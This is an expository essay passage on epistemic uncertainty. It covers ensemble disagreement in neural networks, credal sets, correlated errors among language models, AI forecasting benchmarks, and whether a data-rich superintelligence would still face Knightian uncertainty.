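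The oracle still leaves a choice between self-confirming forecasts. If a program outputs 1 whenever the oracle answers that it probably will, and 0 otherwise, then "yes" and "no" are both correct answers, as 0.1 and 0.9 are in the panic case. The same is true of games with several equilibria. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is an equilibrium too. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and chance.

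## How measured uncertainty in neural networks changes with data and model size

Neural networks provide a practical test of whether more data makes predictions agree. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the network's predictions fit a large set of examples. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so training again with a different seed produces a different network. Researchers have measured how much the predictions of such networks disagree and how this changes with more data or larger models.

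### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the image may be too blurred for anyone to tell, or the training data may have contained few images like it. To distinguish these causes, researchers often train several networks that differ only in their random seed, called a deep ensemble, and compare their predictions. They can also sample sets of weights from an approximate Bayesian posterior. Monte Carlo dropout does this with little compute by switching off random parts of one network each time it makes a prediction.

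The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H, which is 0 when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally probable. If network i gives the probabilities p<sub>i</sub>, and p̄ is the average over all the networks, then

epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − average of H(p<sub>i</sub>).

This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. Researchers attribute the subtracted term to randomness in the data. The table shows the results, in bits, for two networks and two labels.

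| Probabilities of "cat" | Total, H(p̄) | Attributed to randomness | Epistemic uncertainty | Gap between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

When the gap between predictions is small, halving it divides the epistemic uncertainty by about four, so the measure can look negligible while the predictions still differ noticeably.

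The formula for epistemic uncertainty also measures something different from the width of a credal set. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1 and gives each possibility a probability of exactly 0.5. Her credence in heads is 0.5, with a width of 0, but the formula gives her 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. It measures how one probability function spreads probability over hypotheses. Networks that differ only in their random seed resemble samples from one such function, whereas a credal set can contain many such functions.

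Some methods produce ranges instead. *probly* (2026) describes the credal wrapper, which uses the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble's networks give each label as that label's lower and upper probabilities. The credal set contains every distribution within these limits, and its uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For the networks at 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.25 bits, about seven times the mutual information. The networks in *CreINNs* (2024) output probability ranges directly.

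*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) presents credal sets as more agnostic than Bayesian models, which rely on precise priors. But a range from ten runs of one training procedure still depends on that procedure's assumptions. Its width also depends on the number of runs, because adding an eleventh network can widen the range but not narrow it.

The size of a credal set also depends on which networks it includes. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), one method builds a credal set from 20 networks and stops training some of them early, so they fit the data less well. Allowing a worse fit produces larger sets with higher coverage. Like the likelihood cutoff, the permitted loss of fit is a threshold that someone has to choose.

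### More data

In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. This result assumes that different parameter values produce different predictions, but in neural networks many settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the trend directly in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, averaging the results over ten runs at each size. Epistemic uncertainty on a fixed set of test images fell as a power law, N<sup>γ</sup>, where N is the number of training images and γ is negative. They also found power laws with several other methods, including ensembles of five or ten separately trained networks. They conclude that even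 large datasets typically do not make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

The direction of the trend was not always the same, however.

| Networks and method | What increased | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (ResNets), dropout | Data | Fell |
| The same, with sharpness-aware minimization | Data | Rose |
| GPT-2 on modular arithmetic, dropout | Data | Fell, with a slight rise at the end |
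| Phi-2 language model, fine-tuned | Fine-tuning data | Stayed flat |
| Vision transformers, dropout | Model size | Fell slowly |
| ResNets, dropout | Model size | Changed little |
| ResNets, IVON (a Bayesian training method) | Model size | Rose |

Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours weights that fit the data almost as well when changed slightly. Measured uncertainty rose with the number of photographs under this method but fell under ordinary training on the same photographs. Since the evidence was the same, at least one of these trends does not reflect how much the evidence leaves undecided.

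The flat result for Phi-2 also has two possible explanations. Rosso and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's original training used so much data that the fine-tuning data made little difference. But they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of extra weights, and measured uncertainty only about those weights. The measurement could not detect any uncertainty about the rest of the model.

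### Larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement between models can collapse as the models grow. This can happen without any learning. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, so their epistemic uncertainty, measured by their disagreement, is 0.53 bits. If we pair each 0.9 with a 0.1 and average within the pairs, both pairs predict 0.5. The disagreement between the pairs is then 0, and all 0.53 bits are disagreement within them.

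Kirsch compared the predictions of 24 image classifiers, first separately, then averaged in 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. The disagreement between groups fell steadily as the groups grew, even on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training images. In a toy problem with only four data points, groups of up to 64 networks came to agree even far from the data.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks to recognize handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Wider networks were about equally accurate but disagreed with each other less, including on pictures of clothing, which the training data did not contain. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an average of many smaller ones. To test this, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten sub-networks that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. Their disagreement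 largely matched that of ten separately trained networks. Kirsch regards this as consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it. Because the search was designed to find differences, it shows that quite different predictors fit the data but does not show that the original network was averaging them.

Kirsch also cites a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function from the same data, whatever their starting weights. An ensemble of them would agree completely even with a tiny training set, so agreement among large networks does not by itself show that the data were sufficient.

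In language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, the decline is slower than "collapse" suggests. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) made 72 comparisons between public models of similar size and trained small models themselves. In the public families, disagreement was proportional to N<sup>−γ</sup>, where N is now the number of weights and γ was between 0.118 and 0.200. Models ten times as large therefore disagree 24% to 37% less, and halving the disagreement requires models 32 to about 360 times as large. In the small models trained for the study, adding data beyond a moderate amount changed the disagreement little.

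### Agreement at different stages of training

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks disagreement between runs during training. It compares five runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differ only in their random seed.

At first, every model gave all words nearly the same probability. Between training steps 16 and 256, the models' predictions became much more alike because they all matched the overall frequency of each word while mostly ignoring the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context, each in a different way, and their predictions diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the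 models disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning.

Each model's predictions improved almost throughout. The models agreed closely at step 256 because they had all learned the same crude summary of the data, and over the next steps they disagreed more as their predictions improved. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), who released most of these training runs in *PolyPythias*, found that training generally follows a highly consistent course across seeds, with some outliers.

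### What an ensemble leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The available models may be unable to represent the truth, or the training method may bias them away from it. The predictions also depend on which examples happened to be in the training data and on random choices during training. Finally, conditions may change between training and use. A standard deep ensemble varies only the random choices made during training.

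Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. Training usually limits a network's complexity, and here that limit smooths out the oscillations in every member of the ensemble. All the members miss the curve in the same way, so their epistemic uncertainty is low, and the ensemble attributes the error to noise in the data.

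*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) partly defends ensembles that vary only the random choices in training. In its experiments, these choices contributed more to the variation between networks than the particular sample of data did, so such an ensemble captures most of that variation. This result does not address errors that every network shares.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an equation for how much the members share. Let a model's excess error be its prediction error beyond what the randomness of text makes unavoidable. If we combine the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, then

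average excess error of a member = disagreement + excess error of the combined prediction.

Disagreement within an ensemble reflects only the first part of the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the second part shrinks faster as models grow, so disagreement accounts for a rising share of the total. This is evidence against the worry that disagreement misses a growing share of the error as models get larger. The share depends on how unpredictable text is, which researchers can only estimate.

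The share also depends on how separately the members were trained. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let several models share the first b steps of a training run of length T, then continue on their own. Compared with fully separate runs, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

0.857 × (b/T)<sup>0.445</sup>.

Sharing half of their training reduces disagreement between models by about 63%, and sharing 90% reduces it by about 82%. Adding separate LoRA weights to one late-stage model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. If ten fine-tuned versions of one language model give similar answers, that is weak evidence that ten models trained from scratch would agree.

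### Networks that agree until conditions change

Even fully separate networks can agree on familiar cases but differ on unfamiliar ones. In an early and systematic demonstration, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the networks were 75.9% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

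D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. Such networks may rely on different features of the images, and testing them on ordinary images does not show which ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed in unusual settings, pairs of the 50 networks gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Larger networks that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images disagreed less, but they still disagreed more on ObjectNet (25%) than on ordinary images (9%).

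The disagreement was useful here because it showed that the training data did not determine how to classify the unfamiliar images. The researchers had to test the networks on those images to find it, since an ensemble that agrees on ordinary photographs may disagree on others.

### Shared mistakes

Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects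 for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one about as often.

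This dependence can also be expressed as the number of independent opinions a group of models is worth. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, n models are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used six leading models to judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the six were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges.

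In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When outcomes are partly random, a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters share mistakes. Two people who gave every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors without making any mistake.

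Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, avoid this problem by using claims that are definitely true or false. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the probability that both accept it is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both accept the same 1% of false claims when their errors are independent, and 4.2% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activations. In the example, this would reduce shared errors only to 3.3%. In the experiment, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method and rose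 slightly with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

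### Do the data fix the answer?

Separately trained networks may agree because the data leave only one reasonable answer. Given the merging theorems, we would expect open-minded learners to find it. But the networks may instead agree because they have similar data and designs, while other models that fit the data equally well would give different answers.

Research on the networks' internal representations, the patterns of numbers they compute for each input, is relevant to the first reading. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks represent data in more similar ways as they get larger, which suggests convergence to a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers test this by checking, for example, whether inputs represented similarly in one network are also represented similarly in another. *Representation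 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

The strength of the evidence for convergence depends on the measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that convergence in how inputs relate to one another extends beyond close neighbours, but weakens when the measure requires exact distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether the overall structure converges is still an open question, because a correction that seemed to rule out this convergence may have artificially removed it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent similarity may reflect spurious correlations.

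Design alone can also produce high similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard similarity index, and trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared designs and shared data statistics, not from a common model of reality. The two scores don't justify that conclusion, since training could remove one kind of similarity while creating another. But they do show that a high score is not enough to establish that the training data made the models similar.

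A better test is to look for models that fit equally well but disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded the members of an ensemble for disagreeing. Disagreement rose, but each member's predictions got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. This is some evidence that the data constrain the answer when predicting ordinary text, at least among models of that design. The data clearly did not constrain the answer for the 50 image classifiers, which were equally accurate but responded very differently to pixelated images.

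In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models' shared mistakes also seem to depend partly on which models were asked, not just on the questions. Their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of five open models that judged the same pairs of answers. Adding those five made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The experiment does not identify why the leading models made the same errors.

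An ensemble gives better evidence that a justified credal set is wide than that it is narrow. If every network in the ensemble fits the data well enough to belong in the set, the set is at least as wide as the range of their predictions. But the set may be much wider, because it would also include well-fitting models with other designs and training methods, most of which nobody has built.

On some questions, networks of every possible design might agree without settling the answer. Suppose that nine in ten articles about a drug say it works, but nobody has tested it and people would have written the same articles whether or not it worked. Networks trained on these articles may all assign a probability of about 0.9 to the next article saying that the drug works. That prediction about articles would be justified, but an agent who began with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for whether the drug works should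 still have that range after reading all of them.

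## Would a data-rich superintelligence still face Knightian uncertainty?

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where an agent can calculate or measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where she cannot. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. In terms of credal sets, an agent faces it when her evidence does not justify any single probability. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, could have read nearly everything people have recorded. Would it still have wide ranges of probabilities, and would they matter?

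### How narrow is narrow enough?

Suppose an AI advises a city on whether to spend 10 million on a flood barrier that would prevent a loss of 100 million. The barrier is worth building if the probability of a flood is above 0.1. If the AI's credal set ranges from 0.30 to 0.34, the expected gain from building is between 20 and 24 million. The AI is effectively sharp, because the remaining width doesn't affect the decision. If the range is 0.01 to 0.20, the expected result runs from a loss of 9 million to a gain of 10 million, so whether the city should build depends on which probability in the range it uses.

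Large decisions usually depend on many uncertain things. Suppose a plan works only if several independent steps all succeed, and the AI's credence range for the success of each step is 0.85 to 0.95.

| Steps | Range for the whole plan | Width | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.44 to 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.32 | 9.2 |
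| 50 | 0.0003 to 0.08 | 0.08 | 260 |

If a plan is worth trying only when its probability of success is above 0.1, the AI is effectively sharp about plans with five, ten or fifty steps, but not about the plan with twenty. Anthony DiGiovanni argues more generally in *Should you go with your best guess?* that moderate imprecision about each of many variables can leave severe imprecision about the value of an action. Learning about some of the variables may not be enough. If the AI discovered that ten of the twenty steps each had a probability of exactly 0.9, its range for the plan would still be 0.07 to 0.21, which includes 0.1.

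The calculation assumes that one member of the set assigns a low probability to every step and another assigns a high probability to every step. Suppose instead that the AI has a long record of similar plans, in which 90% of steps succeeded, and knows that these twenty steps are typical. Every member must then assign the steps an average probability of 0.9, although the probability of any one step can still range from 0.85 to 0.95. The range for the whole plan narrows to between 0.118 and 0.122. Data can therefore make the probability of the whole plan nearly precise even if the probability of each step remains imprecise, provided that the record applies to the case.

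### Universal induction

The strongest theoretical case for sharpness comes from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The agent encodes all her observations as a string of zeros and ones. Her hypotheses are all the programs that could produce such a string on some general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The probability M(x) of observing a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, excluding those that only add redundant bits to a shorter program.

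Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a striking guarantee for this method. If the shortest program for an endless sequence has K bits, then

sum over all t of (1 − M(bit t | earlier bits)) ≤ K ln 2.

That program contributes 2<sup>−K</sup> to the probability of every opening stretch of the sequence, so this probability never falls below 2<sup>−K</sup>. It is also the product of the probabilities p that the agent gave to each bit in the stretch, so the sum of −ln p over those bits is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the agent's errors, measured as 1 − p, also add up to at most K ln 2. If K is 1,000, this total is at most about 693, so the agent gives the correct next bit a probability below 0.9 fewer than 7,000 times in an endless sequence.

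A similar bound holds for random sequences. The agent's opinions merge with the true probabilities whenever some program can compute those probabilities, and she does not have to assume that the observations are exchangeable or stationary.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. After a million ones in a row, the method assigns a higher probability to a zero than after 982,093 ones, because "a million" has a shorter description. The guarantee is also weaker when only part of the sequence follows a rule. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers sequences in which, for example, every second bit repeats the one before it. The errors on the repeated bits still tend to zero, but their sum can be infinite.

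Universal induction also treats an agent's whole experience as one sequence, so what she learned from earlier problems becomes her prior for the next. An AI with records of millions of coins and the people who toss them would not be completely ignorant about an unfamiliar coin. It can also study far more data than a person can for each new question. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks AI's main advantage in forecasting is its speed and capacity, since it can do in half an hour research that would take a skilled human forecaster a week. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question.

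### How good are AI forecasts?

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten AI forecasters with a team of ten human professionals. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the human team's, so 0 is a draw. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, so it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Its average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, a gap of about 0.3%. That is statistically indistinguishable from a draw, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

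A second comparison is between AI models and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated the superforecasters' lead over LLMs at 0.017 in average squared error, or about a year of AI progress. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

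Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, that many of the questions can be answered from databases, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices in an earlier test that showed it those prices. The objection about the date of the human forecasts does not affect the Metaculus result, because Metaculus's professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time.

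However, both comparisons mostly test short-range forecasts. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far on the other benchmark skew towards the shortest horizons. DiGiovanni quotes Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, as finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out.

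A forecaster can also be accurate without being precise. One who says 0.70 may do very well without having any reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.72. If the true frequency is 0.70, it would take about 3,000 resolved questions for the record to favour 0.70 over 0.72 by twenty to one. Rare events require even more data, and distinguishing a probability of 0.001 from 0.002 by the same margin would take almost 10,000 questions. Such small differences matter little for most decisions, but they could matter a great deal for a catastrophe so severe that doubling its probability would change what we should do.

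### Uncertainty that computation removes

AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, but a proof adds no new evidence. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, every coherent probability function that accepts the axioms already gives it a probability of 1. An agent whose credence in the conjecture ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 has not yet worked out what her own assumptions imply. These successes therefore do not show that enough intelligence can remove every uncertainty.

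More computing power can likewise help an AI learn more from existing data, by finding patterns that people missed or simulating what a theory predicts. But it cannot reveal the colours of marbles in a sealed urn. At best, the AI reaches the conclusions that an agent with unlimited computing power would draw from the same data. Would that ideal agent have precise credences?

### The ideal agent's prior

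An appendix to DiGiovanni's essay, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, argues that it might not. An ideal agent considers complete hypotheses about the world, each specifying what exists, what laws the world follows and how it began. To have precise credences, the agent needs a principle that picks out one prior over all these hypotheses.

The principle of indifference gives different probabilities when the same problem is described differently, as the cube factory example showed. With laws of nature, even the set of alternatives is unclear. For example, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but we have no obvious way to decide which other relationships between strength and distance should get the same probability.

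A preference for simpler theories faces a similar difficulty. We can count the 17 fundamental particles in the Standard Model of particle physics, but we have no agreed way to compare the complexity of two sets of laws. Clifton thinks even a superintelligence might find many pairs of theories impossible to rank by simplicity, though it could rank others. Its credal set would then contain a prior for each reasonable ranking.

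Universal induction may not solve this, because it measures simplicity as program length, which depends on the reference machine. Suppose that on some odd machine, "emeralds turn blue tomorrow" is 20 bits shorter than "emeralds stay green". The first hypothesis then starts with about a million times the weight of the second. Both predict the same observations until tomorrow, so no evidence before then can change that ratio.

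Defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a fixed program, and a program of c bits raises the error bound by at most c ln 2. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that the priors of any two machines therefore meet the conditions for merging. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the bound as large as we like. If the credal set contains the priors of all possible machines, it will always include some that are about to be badly wrong, so the range of credences about tomorrow's emeralds never converges to a single value.

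Limiting the set of machines restores learning, as a limit does with Joyce's coin. Suppose the AI picks an ordinary machine and admits only machines that can simulate it, and be simulated by it, with at most 100 extra bits. There are finitely many of these, so after a standard adjustment that turns their weights into proper probabilities, Schervish and Seidenfeld's theorem applies and the whole set merges. No member's error bound rises by more than about 69. But the evidence does not determine which ordinary machine to pick or where to set the limit on extra bits.

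Clifton expects many machines to seem equally natural, so a set of priors would remain even after we exclude the silly ones. A reader of the essay objected that we exclude silly priors using the same kind of intuitions that give us a best guess. DiGiovanni accepts that the boundary is vague, but thinks ranges should be narrow in proportion to the weight of the evidence and how much principles such as simplicity can settle. This seems right about emeralds, where nearly all reasonable standards agree, but it leaves ranges wide where those standards conflict.

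Even a single machine leaves some imprecision. Some programs stop producing output, so the weights for the next bit can add up to less than 1. If the programs give a first bit of 0 a weight of 0.6 and a first bit of 1 a weight of 0.3, 0.1 is left unassigned. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers treating the weights as lower probabilities, which gives 0 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. As in a contamination set, the missing weight can then go to almost any future, so pointwise conditioning need not narrow the range.

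Real AI systems face a further problem, because no program can compute Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. Neth uses a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam to argue that computable approximations lose the guarantee of merging. For any computable prior, one can build a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the prior makes more likely. The prior never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of 0, even though a program can produce it. Another computable prior might predict this sequence perfectly. Two approximations can therefore disagree about what is impossible, and shared evidence may increase their disagreement.

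Neth's argument shows that no actual AI has a guarantee covering every computable world, but this may not matter often. A process that proved all of an AI's predictions wrong would have to track what the AI was about to predict. Coins and planets don't do this, but a rival AI might, as in games where each player tries to outguess the other.

### Possibilities no one has thought of

Bayesian updating needs a list of hypotheses, and the truth may be missing from it. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. An agent can reserve some probability for "something else", but she does not know how well an unknown hypothesis would fit her data. Suppose she reserves 0.05, and her data had a probability of only 0.01 under the hypotheses on her list. If the probability of the data under "something else" could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior probability of "something else" ranges from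 0 to 0.84.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that universal induction solves this problem in principle, because its list already contains every computable hypothesis. When scientists think of a new theory, they can give it a starting weight based on its length and then count the old evidence for or against it. A theory that merely builds in the data will be long, so it starts with little weight.

An actual AI could run only some of these programs, and the rest would be its "something else". It could calculate a limit on the total weight of the programs it couldn't run, but not how well they fit the data. More computing power would reduce this uncertainty, so a superintelligence would probably have much less of it than people do. The uncertainty would be greatest where the AI's best theories fit the data badly.

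### Chaos and distant effects

In a chaotic system, small differences grow into large ones. Tetlock attributes the limits of long-range forecasting to such dynamics. Chaos makes the future uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily make credences imprecise.

A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Each step removes the number's first binary digit. An AI that knows the first 30 digits of the starting number can predict with certainty which half of the interval the number will be in at the start and after each of the first 29 steps. Making its measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend its predictions by only about ten steps.

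Suppose the AI's credence that the first unknown digit is 1 ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, because some members of its credal set put more probability towards one end of the remaining interval and others towards the other. If their densities are straight lines, the range for the next digit is 0.375 to 0.625, and by the tenth unknown digit it is 0.4995 to 0.5005. Chaos has made the members' forecasts nearly the same, even though they differ about the true value. This requires that the AI knows the law of the system and that no member concentrates its probability on a few exact values. Under similar conditions, an AI might have a nearly precise credence, close to the usual frequency, that it will rain on a given day next year.

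Chaotic side effects don't necessarily make decisions difficult either. Leaving home a minute later might cause or prevent a distant storm, but if the agent has no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, these possibilities cancel out.

Other distant effects are not symmetrical in this way. DiGiovanni describes an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which could speed up innovation, strain resources, reduce the number of wild animals and change the risk of human extinction. There are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Some reasonable probability functions favour the bed net charity, and others favour the wish charity.

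More evidence may not resolve such a conflict. DiGiovanni considers whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe for humanity. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back careful developers while reckless ones continue. Suppose the agent's probability that a pause would reduce the risk ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, and the agent then gets evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if a pause would reduce the risk as if it wouldn't. The range becomes 0.39 to 0.69, which still includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it remains unsettled whether a pause is more likely to help than not. Evidence would need to favour one side by a factor of about 1.9 to settle even that question.

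Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, replies that forecasters' guesses about hard geopolitical questions beat chance, so similar guesses about which actions do good should be better than nothing. AI forecasters now do about as well as leading human ones, so this argument applies to them too. DiGiovanni answers that we would first need to know how well this skill transfers to unprecedented events, and our credence about that may also be imprecise. Lewis's argument works for outcomes that resemble ones forecasters have been tested on, but we have no scores to extrapolate from for effects centuries away.

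### Radical uncertainty in business and politics

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that many important decisions concern situations too unfamiliar and changeable for meaningful probabilities. One of their examples is the 2011 American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Advisers gave President Obama very different probabilities that bin Laden was there, and he felt that the numbers disguised the uncertainty.

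The case was unique, but better surveillance could settle whether a particular man lives in a particular house. An AI that could combine many more records might have had a much narrower range. A question about a one-off event is therefore not necessarily Knightian. How the raid would affect politics fifty years later is a better candidate for Knightian uncertainty.

Management scholars have a similar debate about entrepreneurs. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as lowering the cost of prediction, though they accept that it predicts poorly where relevant data are scarce. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, David Townsend and colleagues are more doubtful. They name four sources of Knightian uncertainty: ignorance, indeterminism, the novelty that people create, and competitors who respond to one another.

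Data reduce ignorance, but they help less with uncertainty that comes from competition. If an AI tells every firm that a market is underserved, they may all enter it and make the forecast false. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds that existing tests have not established whether AI forecasts have such effects.

### Which questions would stay open?

How imprecise a data-rich AI would be depends on the question, as the table shows.

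| Question | What bears on it | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Will this borrower repay a loan? | Millions of similar cases | Narrow while conditions stay similar |
| Will it rain here a year from today? | Long weather records | Narrow, near the usual frequency |
| Does this conjecture follow from the axioms? | Computation | 0 or 1 once someone proves or refutes it |
| Will this unusual plan succeed? | Records of similar steps | Narrow only if the records clearly apply |
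| What would an untried policy have done? | Assumptions about outcomes no one observed | Wide until someone runs a suitable experiment |
| Will a rival enter this market? | The rival's response to the forecast | Depends on what the AI announces |
| Will this action make the world better in 500 years? | Very little that separates the competing views | Wide |

For the first few kinds of question, a superintelligence would probably have effectively sharp credences in almost every decision. Even the last kind need not cause problems if the action has large, well-understood benefits and the agent cares mainly about those. DiGiovanni points out that no reasonable credal set makes it permissible to wander blindly into traffic if the goal is to avoid injury.

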